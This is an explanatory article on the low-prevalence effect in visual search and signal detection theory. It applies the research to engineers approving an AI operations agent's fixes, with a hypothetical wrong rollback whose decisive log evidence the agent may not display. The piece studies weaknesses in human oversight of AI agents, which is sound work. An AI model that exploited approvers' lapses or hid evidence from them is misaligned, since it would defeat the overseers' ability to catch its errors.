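# The low-prevalence effect and missed errors when AI agents are usually right

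## Rare targets and the job of approving an AI agent's fix

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency of people to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A target is whatever a person is searching for, such as a knife in a suitcase or a tumour in a breast X-ray, and prevalence is the share of cases that contain one. Many of the most important searches outside the laboratory are for rare things. Breast screening in North America finds roughly three or four cancers per thousand women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, whereas the standard laboratory search task has a target in half of its trials. Targets may also be rare in a newer job, in which an engineer approves or rejects the repairs that an AI agent proposes for a failing computer system. The targets there are wrong repairs, and the agent seldom proposes one.

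Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, measured the effect with an artificial version of baggage screening. Twelve observers looked at pictures that each showed 3, 6, 12 or 18 objects and decided whether one of the objects was a tool. The objects were semi-transparent photographs that overlapped on a background of visual noise, roughly as the contents of a bag overlap in an X-ray. Each observer judged 200 pictures in which 50% contained a tool, 200 in which 10% did, and 2,000 in which 1% did. Feedback and a points system gave the observers some reason to try.

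The observers missed 7% of the tools when prevalence was 50%, 16% when it was 10%, and 30% when it was 1%. They also answered "no tool" faster when tools were rare.

Those percentages are based on few targets. Each observer in the 1% condition saw only 20 tools in 2,000 pictures and, at the average rate, missed six of them. Observers in the 10% condition also saw 20 tools each and missed about three. With only twelve people and twenty tools each, the exact figures are less reliable than the overall pattern of more misses when targets are rarer. That pattern has held up in other experiments. In one that Wolfe describes in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, members of the public looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage and missed about 20% of them at 50% prevalence and about 40% at 2%. The guns and knives were the same in both conditions,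 so the rare ones were not harder to see. The miss rate doubled in that experiment rather than quadrupling, so a multiplier measured on one task shouldn't be assumed to apply to another.

Not counting pictures where an observer reported a tool that was not there, the observers had a lower overall error rate when tools were rare. Six misses in 2,000 answers is an error rate of 0.3%, while seven misses in 200 answers, the average at 50% prevalence, is 3.5%. Someone who pressed "no tool" 2,000 times without looking would have scored 99%. A manager who judges searchers by their share of correct answers will therefore rate them highest when tools are rare, which is when they miss the largest share of the tools.

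### Two kinds of error, and two reasons for them

A yes-or-no search has four possible outcomes. When a case contains a target, the searcher either reports it (a hit) or passes the case (a miss). When it contains none, the searcher either correctly passes it or reports a target anyway (a false alarm). The miss rate counts only cases that contain a target, so when targets are rare it can be high while overall accuracy is close to perfect.

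Two people can have the same miss rate for different reasons, which psychologists separate with two measures. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is how well the evidence lets a person tell targets from non-targets, whatever their bias towards one answer. A blurred image lowers it. The decision criterion, written c, is how much evidence a person requires before reporting a target. A searcher who requires more is called "conservative" and produces both fewer hits and fewer false alarms. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes this as the usual pattern at low prevalence.

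In Scientific American, Wolfe illustrates the difference with a walk on which a companion asks you to look for lions. In a city park, you glance around, and if something light brown moves at the edge of your vision, you are reluctant to shout. On the Serengeti, you may look all day and shout at the same brown blur. Your eyesight, and so the quality of the evidence, is the same in both places, but in the park you need more evidence before you say "lion" and you stop looking sooner. As Wolfe says, this is entirely reasonable when looking for lions in a city park, but the same behaviour is a problem when the rare target is a bomb.

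### What an on-call engineer approves

Companies that run software around the clock usually keep an engineer on call, reachable day and night. Team members take turns, often a week at a time. Monitoring software tracks measurements such as the share of customers' requests that fail, and alerts the engineer by phone when one crosses a limit. An incident is a period when the service is broken or badly degraded. The engineer's first duty is to end it, and a full explanation can wait until morning. Much of the work consists of a few actions: going back to the previous version of a program (a rollback), restarting something, adding machines, or switching off a feature.

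An AI operations agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that does the first part of this work. When an alert arrives, the agent reads it along with recent changes to the system and the logs, which are the time-stamped lines that programs write about their own activity. It then names a probable cause and proposes a change that should end the incident. This is called a remediation proposal, and the on-call engineer who must accept or reject it before it runs is the approver. The approver typically sees a short statement of the cause, some log lines the agent chose as evidence, and the exact change. If the approver accepts, the change runs on the live system. If not, the approver has to find another fix while customers wait.

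In a hypothetical case, an online shop's checkout program records orders in a database. At 02:10 an automatic process deploys a new version, release 214. At 02:14 an alert goes out that one order in eight is failing. The agent finds log lines showing that the program gave up waiting for the database. It names release 214 as the cause and proposes rolling back to release 213.

In the sound version of this proposal, release 214 has a bug that opens database connections and never closes them, so eventually none are left. The first failed wait for a connection in the logs is at 02:11, a minute after the release. The rollback removes the bug, and orders go through again within minutes.

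In the wrong version, the alert, the stated cause and the proposed rollback are word for word the same. But a nightly reporting job has locked the orders table, and the first wait failed at 02:06, four minutes before release 214 went in. Rolling back to release 213 does not remove the lock, and it makes the failures worse. Release 214 changed the format in which the database stores orders, and release 213 cannot write the new format, so the rollback raises the share of orders that fail from one in eight to all of them. The approver could have caught the mistake by checking the time of the first failure or the list of changes in release 214, but the agent may not have displayed either. An escaped wrong fix is a wrong proposal that an approver accepts and that then runs.

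This arrangement is common, at least in network management. TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey in which Bob Laliberte, an analyst at theCUBE Research, asked 330 IT professionals how they used AI in networking decisions. Sixty percent used AI recommendations together with automation that a person triggers. Another 28.5% let the AI act on its own, 10% took recommendations only, and 1.2% used AI only for alerts. The survey did not cover on-call work in general, and it does not show how closely people read a recommendation before acting on it. Reviewers face pressure to read quickly. Roy Illsley, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told TechTarget that companies will at some point want people out of the loop because people slow everything down.

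The low-prevalence effect becomes a worry once an agent is usually right, and that may not describe every product or team. In a survey by EMA, an IT research firm, 47% of participants said that their AI tools for network management gave false or mistaken insights "somewhat to very often". A mistaken insight is not yet a wrong fix, but a team with tools like those would have a general quality problem that its approvers would notice, rather than a low-prevalence problem.

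### Treating a wrong fix as a target

Approving an AI agent's fixes can be compared to searching images of bags. Each case is a proposed fix instead of an image, and the target is a wrong fix.

| | Searching for a tool or weapon | Approving an agent's fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of bags that contain one | Share of proposed fixes that are wrong |
| "Target present" | Report it | Reject the proposal |
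| "Target absent" | Pass the bag | Approve the proposal |
| Hit | Report a real weapon | Reject a wrong fix |
| Miss | Pass a bag with a weapon in it | Approve a wrong fix |
| False alarm | Report a weapon in a harmless bag | Reject a sound fix |

Two terms from search research can be confusing when applied to approving fixes. By the research definition, a "conservative" approver needs a lot of evidence before rejecting a change, and so lets more changes through. In ordinary speech, a conservative engineer is one who hesitates to touch a running system. Psychologists also often use "correct rejection" to mean that a searcher rightly answers that there is no target, which in this setting means that the approver approves a sound fix.

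The mapping is a hypothesis. If it holds, approvers will miss a larger share of wrong fixes as the agent improves, even if the remaining wrong fixes are no harder to spot. The approver at the online shop would be more likely to overlook the 02:06 log line after a hundred good rollbacks than after a run in which half were bad.

The two jobs do match in some ways. In both, the person gives one of two answers about a case that stays in view, whereas people in older vigilance research waited for brief signals. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that screening images remain present until the expert chooses to move on, and a proposal awaiting approval also stays on the screen. So an approver who misses the wrong rollback has generally stopped looking too soon, or has looked and judged the evidence too weak to act on.

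Approving a fix differs from the search task in other ways. The observers in 2005 knew what a tool looks like, and any tool present was somewhere in the image. A wrong fix has no characteristic appearance. The rollback to release 213 can be right one night and wrong another, depending on facts about the system that the approver may have to open another screen to find. Unlike an X-ray image, a proposed fix also comes with an explanation of why it is right, from a source that has usually been right before. People may check such a source less for reasons that have little to do with how rare its errors are.

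A false alarm also has different consequences in the two jobs. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes how a bag that an airport screener reports as suspicious goes to a secondary search, typically a test for traces of explosives and a search by hand. Other people or equipment then determine whether the bag is a threat, and the passenger loses some time. An approver who rejects a sound rollback often has no second check to rely on. The outage continues, and the approver must diagnose it alone. This seems likely to push approvers towards "approve" more strongly than screeners towards "pass", though that is an inference from the two jobs, not a measurement.

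An approver also sees far fewer cases than an observer in the search experiment. Suppose an approver reviews ten proposals a week and one in a hundred is wrong. A wrong fix then turns up about once in ten weeks, and the approver would need 200 weeks, nearly four years, to see 20 of them, the number of tools each observer met in the 1% condition. Habits that form over 2,000 quick decisions might not form at that pace. They might equally form more firmly, since the approver may have forgotten the last wrong fix by the time the next one arrives. Either way, a team cannot learn an approver's miss rate by waiting for misses to appear in the incident records. The evidence has to come from search tasks, where experimenters can count misses, and from studies of people checking machines. Anything it implies about approving fixes remains an inference until someone runs the experiment on approvers.

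## Why people miss what is rare

Someone who wants to make as few errors as possible should miss more targets when targets become rare. This follows from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence. So the observers who missed 30% of the tools at 1% prevalence need not have been careless. Researchers can also use the theory to calculate how much misses should rise and compare that with what people do. Psychologists still disagree about whether the calculation explains the whole effect.

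### How an ideal observer decides

In signal detection theory, each case gives the observer an impression of some strength. A harmless bag usually gives a weak impression of danger, and a bag with a gun a strong one. But a hairdryer can look a little like a gun, and a gun seen end-on can be hard to recognize, so the two sets of impressions overlap. In the simplest version, both sets follow bell curves with the same spread, and the observer reports a target whenever the impression is stronger than some cut-off.

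Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The decision criterion, c, is the distance from the cut-off to the point halfway between the peaks. A researcher cannot observe either one directly, but can work out both from the hit rate H, as a share of the cases with a target, and the false-alarm rate F, as a share of the cases without one:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

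c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. When c is 0, the observer leans towards neither answer. A positive c means that the observer is conservative.

The best place for the cut-off depends on how common targets are and on what each kind of error costs. Call the prevalence p, and suppose that an impression is L times as likely to come from a case with a target as from a case without one. L is the likelihood ratio of that impression. The odds that the case contains a target are then L × p/(1 − p). Reporting a target is the cheaper choice, on average, when those odds are greater than the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. So an ideal observer, meaning one who makes the best possible use of the evidence, reports a target only when L is greater than

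β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

With two bell curves of equal spread, this puts the criterion at c = ln(β) / d′, where ln is the natural logarithm.

An observer with a d′ of 2 who regards the two errors as equally bad has a β of 1 at 50% prevalence. The criterion is then neutral, and the observer misses about 16% of targets and raises a false alarm in about 16% of the other cases. At 2% prevalence β is 49, so the observer should pass a case unless the impression is at least 49 times as likely to come from a target as from a non-target. An observer who follows this rule misses about 83% of targets, even though d′ is still 2.

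| Prevalence | β | Criterion c | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 9 | 1.10 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 49 | 1.95 | 83% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 99 | 2.30 | 90% | 0.05% |

At 2% prevalence, 1,000 cases contain 20 targets. An observer who kept the neutral criterion would miss about 3 of them and raise about 156 false alarms, for a total of about 159 errors. The ideal observer would raise only one or two false alarms and make about 18 errors in total, but would miss about 17 of the 20 targets.

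Few people would want an airport to work that way, because a missed bomb is much worse than an unnecessary bag search. At 2% prevalence, the formula requires a miss to be 49 times as bad as a false alarm before β returns to 1 and the neutral criterion is best. At 1% prevalence, a miss must be 99 times as bad. If it is only ten times as bad, the ideal observer at 2% prevalence still misses 42% of targets.

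People also seem to adjust less well to unequal payoffs than to rarity. According to the abstract of a review of experiments, reproduced on the website Behaviorist Book Club, people set their criterion close to the best one when one category was more common than the other. They did not when the payoffs were unequal instead, even where the best criterion was the same. If that carries over to search, telling people that a miss is very serious will shift their criterion less than it should.

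Better evidence reduces misses with fewer false alarms than giving misses more weight does. At 2% prevalence, an ideal observer with a d′ of 3 who weights misses and false alarms equally misses 42% of targets. An ideal observer with a d′ of 2 who weights a miss ten times as heavily as a false alarm misses the same share, but raises about 36 false alarms in 1,000 cases, compared with two or three for the first observer. Evidence in real work is often poorer than in the laboratory. Manavalan, Lee and Vilares (2026) point out in *The influence of visibility and prevalence rate on visual search* that most experiments on the effect have shown observers everything in full view, whereas real targets are often partly hidden.

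In the rollback at the online shop, the log showed a first failure before release 214 went in. That log line is far more than 49 times as likely if the release did not cause the failures than if it did, so an ideal observer who saw it would reject the rollback at any prevalence in the table. The calculation can therefore justify the decision of an approver who saw an ambiguous sign and let the change through, but it does not cover an approver who never opened the log.

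### Do people move their criterion?

Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), ran a version of the tool search in which the objects did not overlap. Ten of their observers did the ordinary task, with 200 pictures at 50% prevalence, 200 at 10% and 1,000 at 2%. The experimenters announced the prevalence before every set of 200 pictures and never told the observers whether their answers were right. As prevalence fell, the observers' miss rate rose from 10% to 19% to 31%, and their false alarm rate fell from 0.70% to 0.22% to 0.06%.

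Putting those averages into the two formulas gives a d′ of about 3.7 at all three prevalences, while c rises from 0.6 to 1.0 to 1.4. These estimates are rough, because a calculation on group averages can differ from one made person by person. Still, as prevalence fell, the observers saw tools equally well but became steadily less willing to report one. With a d′ of 3.7, and with misses and false alarms treated as equally bad, the ideal criterion would rise by about 1.05 between 50% and 2% prevalence. Theirs rose by about 0.8, roughly three-quarters of that, from a starting point that was already conservative.

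The ten-person sample is small, but the same pattern appears across the literature. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis published in July, pools 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compares a low prevalence, between 1% and 30%, with a medium one, between 40% and 60%. Effect sizes are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread among individuals, with a correction for small samples.

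For the criterion, the effect size (g) was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), with the minus sign meaning that observers were more conservative when targets were rare. If individual criteria follow a bell curve, the average observer at low prevalence was more conservative than about 96% of observers at medium prevalence. For sensitivity, g was 0.13 (−0.11 to 0.37), which is not significantly different from zero, although a small loss of sensitivity when targets are rare is still possible.

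The size of the shift varied widely between studies. Caruso and colleagues estimate that the criterion effect in a new study could fall between −3.50 and −0.10, so it should point the same way but could be very small or very large. The gap between the two prevalences explained some of the variation. Each additional percentage point was associated with a shift 0.054 larger in g, so a drop to 2% should produce a shift about 0.4 larger than a drop to 10% from the same starting prevalence. They found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, between kinds of image, or between tasks with and without time limits.

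Trial-level feedback made a larger difference. When experimenters told observers after each decision whether it was right, the shift was 0.97 larger, though the interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) found no reliable rise in misses when prevalence fell from 80% to 20% without feedback. In the meta-analysis, feedback summarized after each block of trials had no detectable effect, but all six estimates came from one publication.

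The estimate of −1.80 may overstate the average shift. Smaller studies reported larger shifts than bigger ones, which happens when researchers or journals publish striking results and leave dull ones unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are the more likely cause, and argue that unpublished null results could hardly overturn an effect this large. Selective publication and real differences may both have contributed. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified for the analysis, because the publications did not report enough data.

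Most of the low-prevalence conditions used rates between 2% and 5%, and few studies tested rates below 1%. Cancer prevalence in breast screening is below 1%, as would be the error rate faced by people approving the proposals of an AI agent that was wrong once in several hundred. The relation between prevalence and criterion looked roughly linear over the range tested, but we can't extend it to one case in a thousand with much confidence.

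### Deciding when to stop looking

A single cut-off doesn't account for when a searcher gives up. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed a model with two thresholds, and most later work starts from it. The searcher attends to one object at a time and uses the decision criterion to judge whether it is a target. If the searcher judges that it is, they report it and the search ends. Otherwise, they move on to the next object, until the search reaches the quitting threshold and they answer that there is no target. Low prevalence raises the decision criterion and lowers the quitting threshold, so people need stronger evidence to call something a target and examine fewer objects before giving up.

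Stopping early and applying a stricter criterion each lower the chance of finding a tool, and their effects multiply. Suppose a picture contains 12 objects, and a searcher at high prevalence inspects all of them and recognises 90% of the tools inspected, missing 10%. At low prevalence, the same searcher stops after 10 objects and recognises only 80% of the tools inspected. Stopping early alone would raise the miss rate to 25%, and the stricter criterion alone would raise it to 20%. Together they raise it to 33%.

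Wolfe and Van Wert tested an older, simpler explanation for missing rare targets, that people press the "no" key so often that they speed up and make mistakes. They ran a simulated baggage search with a target in 98% of the bags, where repetition should have made the "yes" answers fast. The "yes" answers did not speed up, but the rare "no" answers became much slower, and observers raised more false alarms. People who expect a target keep searching for it and accept weaker evidence that they have found it.

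In a second experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert raised and lowered prevalence in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. Observers' criterion and the time they took to answer "no" both followed the wave, but their sensitivity and the time they took to find a target that was there did not change. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that a model with only one overall criterion could not account for the results. In *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times*, Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe (2011) note that criterion and quitting time in this experiment lagged somewhat behind the true prevalence, as one would expect if people estimate prevalence from their last few dozen cases.

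The model has at least one gap. It assumes that anyone who stops without finding a target answers "no". But Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Target-present guessing as a function of target prevalence and accumulated information*, note that observers raise very many false alarms when targets are common. Some people evidently stop looking and then guess "yes" because that answer has often been right. At low prevalence, the same habit would lead them to guess "no", and nobody could tell those guesses from ordinary quitting by the answers alone.

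The quitting threshold can also change for reasons other than prevalence. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* reports experiments in which researchers tracked people's eyes and secretly added a target to the display after a set delay, which let them control how long a successful search took. When targets appeared after two seconds, people gave up on empty displays more than three seconds (25%) sooner than people who searched without this manipulation. They also looked at fewer objects before answering "no" than people whose targets appeared after four seconds. People seem to learn how long a search usually takes and stop at about that point. An approver whose past rejections each took one glance at the proposal might learn to stop after one glance, though nobody has tested this.

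Haste may not fully explain why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff discuss an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues penalized observers with "speeding tickets" for answering too fast. The observers slowed down but still missed a relatively high share of the rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff objected that people might have waited before they searched, in which case the extra time would not have helped. They may be right, but the two-threshold model also predicts this result, since extra time does not loosen a criterion that is too strict.

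### Where the eyes go

Eye tracking can distinguish targets that a searcher never looked at from those they looked at and dismissed, and both kinds of miss happen. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look directly at fewer objects in each trial as prevalence falls, which fits a lower quitting threshold. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) summarises two eye-tracking studies from 2015, which found that people often miss rare targets because they never look at them. When people do look at a rare target, they are more likely to reject it as harmless than if it were common. They also take longer to look at a rare target, and longer to recognise it once they do.

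One of those two studies, *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015), used both ordinary search and rapid serial presentation, in which pictures appear one after another at a pace the experimenter sets, so the observer cannot stop early. Observers failed to perceive rare targets in both. Other experimenters have had people look for two targets at once, one common and one rare, with a target in half of the displays so that they don't settle into a run of "no" answers. People still overlook the rare target more often than the common one, mainly because they look at it without recognising it.

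The two failures need different remedies. Displaying the 02:06 log line to the approver can help only if they would not otherwise have opened the log. If the incident record contains only "approved", a reader cannot tell which failure occurred.

### Slips of the finger

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that observers who missed the tool had often noticed it, but only just after pressing the well-practised "no" key. So they gave ten more observers the same task with an extra key that let them reverse their answer to the previous picture.

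These observers used the key almost entirely to correct misses (94% of all corrections). Before the corrections, their miss rates were 8%, 19% and 27% as prevalence fell, about the same as in the group without the key. The corrections lowered these rates to 4%, 10% and 10%, and the effect of prevalence was no longer statistically significant. So at 2% prevalence, observers had noticed nearly two-thirds of the tools they had just missed. The group without the key also showed signs of noticing their misses. They spent 161 milliseconds longer on the pictures just after a missed tool than on those just before it, although nobody had told them about the miss.

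The data are too weak to support the claim that the effect vanished, though. The miss rate in the correction group still rose from 4% to 10%, and with ten people who each saw 20 rare tools, a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach significance.

Van Wert and colleagues replied in 2009 with three experiments that used realistic X-ray images of luggage. The effect persisted both when observers could correct their previous answer and when they had to confirm each answer. The difference in images probably explains the conflicting results. Fleck and Mitroff's pictures showed separate objects on a white background, where a hammer is easy to recognize once someone looks at it. Objects overlap in an X-ray image, so an observer may look straight at a weapon without recognizing it.

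Rich, Kunar and colleagues (2008), in *Why do we miss rare targets?*, reached a similar view using simpler shapes. They compared a search where the target stands out at once with one where observers have to check item by item. Prevalence affected both. When observers had to wait before answering, the effect disappeared in the easier search, which suggests that those misses were slips of the finger. It remained in the harder search, where observers seemed to have stopped looking too early.

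How often finger slips matter depends on how fast and how easy the task is. Fleck and Mitroff pointed out that their observers answered in under three seconds on average, 1,400 times in one session, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image and read fewer than 100 a day. They did not expect finger slips to explain what radiologists miss. An approver reading an agent's proposal is closer to the radiologist, unless approving takes only a tap on a notification. Noticing a slip late also helps an approver less than it helps someone in a laboratory, because an approved rollback may already have run.

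### Wandering minds

Dewis and colleagues have proposed a different cause, that long runs of empty cases bore people until they stop thinking about the task. They tested 60 people online, after excluding 11 others who had paused too long or answered implausibly fast. Everyone searched 1,420 displays for a coloured T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for 27 people and in 50% for the other 33. After one display in four, people reported whether they had just been thinking about the search or about something else. The researchers gave no feedback, because people who learned of an error might have blamed it on a wandering mind.

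In displays that contained a T, people missed more when they reported mind wandering, and this effect was larger in the low-prevalence group. That group also reported more mind wandering. The best-fitting statistical model predicted misses from mind wandering alone. One measure favoured it by between eight and ten to one over models that also included prevalence. Models that left out mind wandering did far worse.

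The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A second measure, which estimates how well each model would predict new data, did not distinguish the best model from models that included prevalence. In the fullest model, prevalence still had a clear effect of its own. Dewis and colleagues conclude that mind wandering explains much of the effect but not all of it, partly because a complete explanation would be hard to reconcile with twenty years of other experiments.

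Mind wandering also affects responses differently from low prevalence. People miss more targets in both cases, but low prevalence leads to fewer false alarms and faster "no" answers, while mind wandering in this experiment came with more false alarms and slightly slower "no" answers. So mind wandering cannot explain why people quit early or become reluctant to report a target. It looks more like a loss of sensitivity (d′). If it caused most of the misses, d′ should fall noticeably at low prevalence. Across the 62 comparisons that Caruso and colleagues pooled, d′ did not reliably fall, though a modest drop would fit their interval.

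The low-prevalence group reported clearly more mind wandering only after displays that contained a T. After displays without one, the difference between the groups was small and could have been zero. This is puzzling because observers cannot know in advance whether a display will contain a T, so if rare targets make minds wander, they should do so equally before both kinds of display. Finding a T may make people say that they were concentrating, and missing one may make them less sure. Some of the reported mind wandering would then be a consequence of the miss. The experimenters did not deliberately make anyone's mind wander, so the data do not show whether the mind wandering or the miss came first.

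Mind wandering and a shift in criterion can both cause misses, and the disagreement is over how many each one causes. Dewis and colleagues suspect that they underestimated the effect of mind wandering, because asking people every few displays whether they are concentrating tends to make them concentrate. A break may be enough for someone who is bored, but someone whose criterion is too strict may need to expect targets more often, which is the idea behind mixing in known targets in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. An approver who sees ten proposals a week is less likely to get bored than someone who searches 1,420 displays in one sitting, so mind wandering from boredom probably applies less to on-call work than the shift in criterion does, although an engineer called at 02:10 may have trouble concentrating for other reasons.

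## How learning the outcome changes the effect

In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, rare targets made people more conservative when they were told after every decision whether it was right. Feedback usually helps people correct their mistakes, but at 2% prevalence a searcher who passes every case is told "correct" 98 times in 100, which may encourage them to keep passing cases.

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, argue that people use feedback on their answers to infer how rare targets are. Someone who mostly answers "no" and keeps being told that this is correct can conclude that targets are rare. Without feedback, the same person can't tell whether targets are rare or being overlooked.

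People may also learn from their errors. At 2% prevalence, the neutral observer in the earlier calculation raised about 156 false alarms in 1,000 cases and missed about three targets. With feedback, that observer would often be told of a false alarm and almost never of a miss. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) suggests that people respond by reporting fewer targets.

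Feedback seems to change where people set their criterion but not how well they tell targets from non-targets. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* describes two experiments, with 518 people in total, in which trial-by-trial feedback reduced bias but did not change sensitivity.

### When people widen the category instead

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues found the opposite of the low-prevalence effect (*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, 2018). In their first experiment, 21 students looked at 1,000 coloured dots, each shown for half a second, and pressed a key for "blue" or "not blue". The colours ranged from very purple to very blue, and nobody told the students whether their answers were right. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For some of the students, that share then fell in steps to 6%. By the last 200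 dots, these students called some in-between dots blue that they had called "not blue" at the start. The students whose dots stayed half blue did not change their answers.

Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change. As a category becomes rare, people widen it to include cases they used to leave out. In signal detection terms, their criterion becomes less conservative, although the researchers did not calculate d′ or c because no objectively correct point separates purple from blue.

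The effect appeared even when the experimenters warned students that blue dots would become less common, asked them to judge the same colour the same way throughout, or reduced the share of blue dots suddenly. Offering $10 to the five most consistent students made the effect smaller but did not remove it. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer shades blue.

Another experiment resembles approving fixes more closely than any search task does. Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to act as members of an ethics board and press "approve" or "reject" for each of 240 short research proposals, which other people had already rated for how ethical they were. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. At first, a third of the proposals were clearly unethical. For some students, that share began to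 fall after 96 proposals and reached about 4% for the last 72. These students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals at the end than at the beginning, while those who kept seeing the original mix did not.

Levari and colleagues think that people judge each case against the others they have recently seen, so a mildly worrying proposal looks worse among harmless ones. Lyu, Levari and colleagues suggest instead that people notice they are answering "no" more often than before and compensate by answering "yes" more. Either habit could persist without feedback, because the person would not learn that the extra "yes" answers were wrong.

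### Switching feedback on and off

To test whether feedback explains the difference, Lyu, Levari and colleagues had the same people judge coloured dots with and without it. They analysed data from 51 people, who each judged 600 dots in each condition. After the first 200, they cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% without telling the participants. After the drop, people called fewer dots blue when they had feedback, as the low-prevalence effect predicts, and more when they didn't. Their sensitivity stayed about the same in both conditions.

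A second experiment used shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, with rounded shapes becoming rare. Feedback again made people more conservative. Without feedback, the effect reversed only for people who had not yet done the feedback condition. When prevalence fell, those who had done it first kept the conservative criterion they had just learned.

The tasks with dots and shapes show the clearest full reversals of the low-prevalence effect. In search tasks, Cox found a partial reversal. When targets were rare and the 98 participants got no feedback, they raised more false alarms, but their misses did not reliably increase.

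Results for face matching are mixed. In this task, people decide whether two photographs show the same person, and the targets are pairs that do not match. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment by Papesh and colleagues in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only with feedback. The blood-cell paper by Lyu and colleagues adds that, without feedback, Papesh's participants showed a small reversal, missing somewhat fewer mismatches and raising more false alarms when mismatches were rare. It also cites Davis and colleagues, who found a reversal when people did not know the prevalence, and Weatherford and colleagues, who found no significant change.

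In two experiments with medical images, the effect disappeared without feedback but did not reverse. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe asked people to pick out blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. With feedback, the 25 novices became more conservative, meaning less willing to report a blast cell, when prevalence fell from 50% to 20%. Among those who began without feedback, the average criterion went from 0.04 to −0.09, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Medical professionals showed the same pattern, though their shift with feedback was smaller.

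Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, collected more than 300,000 judgments from 803 people who used a phone app to sort photographs of skin into melanomas and harmless moles. With feedback, their criterion was more conservative at 20% prevalence than at 50%. Without feedback, it was slightly less conservative at 20% prevalence (0.31) than at 50% (0.34), but the difference was not significant. With this much data, a large reversal would probably have shown up.

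The low-prevalence effect persisted without feedback when drivers judged road hazards. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed drivers dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard that needed an immediate response. With feedback, drivers' miss rate was more than twice as high when 4% of clips contained a hazard as when 50% did.

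Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed the data using 48 other drivers' ratings of how dangerous each clip looked, from 0 to 1. They estimated how dangerous a clip had to look before drivers were as likely to answer "hazard" as "no hazard". With feedback, this threshold was 0.30 higher at low prevalence. Without feedback it was 0.13 higher, a smaller but still significant difference. Caruso and colleagues nevertheless cite this work as a case in which the effect emerged only with feedback.

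The drivers may still have shown some of the effect because they knew that hazards were rare. Kosovicheva and colleagues told them before each session whether hazards would be rare or frequent, and showed them their overall percentage of correct answers every 60 clips. Fleck and Mitroff's observers also knew the prevalence, and they missed rare tools more often even without feedback. The people judging blood cells had no such information. So feedback may matter mainly because it is one way people learn that targets are rare.

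That cannot be the whole explanation, because students in Levari and colleagues' study still widened the category of blue after being warned about the falling share of blue dots. People can decide for themselves where blue begins, unlike whether a picture contains a hammer. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe suspect that reversals are more likely when the category has no clear standard, but note that nobody has tested this systematically.

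What people learn from feedback can persist after the feedback stops. In the blood-cell experiment, the novices who began with feedback finished that part at 20% prevalence. In the next part, prevalence returned to 50% and they got no feedback. Their criterion averaged 0.89, and they did not adjust it over the 120 images. At a d′ of about 0.7, roughly these novices' level, a criterion of 0.89 means missing about 70% of targets. The novices who had not yet had feedback had a criterion of 0.04, which at the same d′ means missing about 37%.

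Wolfe found a smaller carry-over with the skin images. A set of 80 images at low prevalence with feedback made people more conservative on the next set, and the time between the two sets made no significant difference. Sets without feedback did not reliably affect the next one.

### What an approver gets to see

Unlike in any of these conditions, an approver's feedback depends on their decision. When they approve a fix, it runs, and they can usually see within minutes whether the failures stop. They seldom learn whether a rejected fix would have worked, because it doesn't run, though they may find out if they later identify the real cause or give up and make the same change themselves.

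Wolfe points out that airport screeners may learn whether they were right to report a suspicious bag, because someone opens it on the spot, but they probably get no feedback when they miss a weapon.

| Outcome | What an approver learns | What an airport screener learns |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pass | The fix works | Usually nothing |
| Miss | The failures usually continue or get worse | Probably nothing |
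| Hit | Only what later diagnosis reveals | Often, that the bag held a threat |
| False alarm | Seldom anything | Often, that the bag was harmless |

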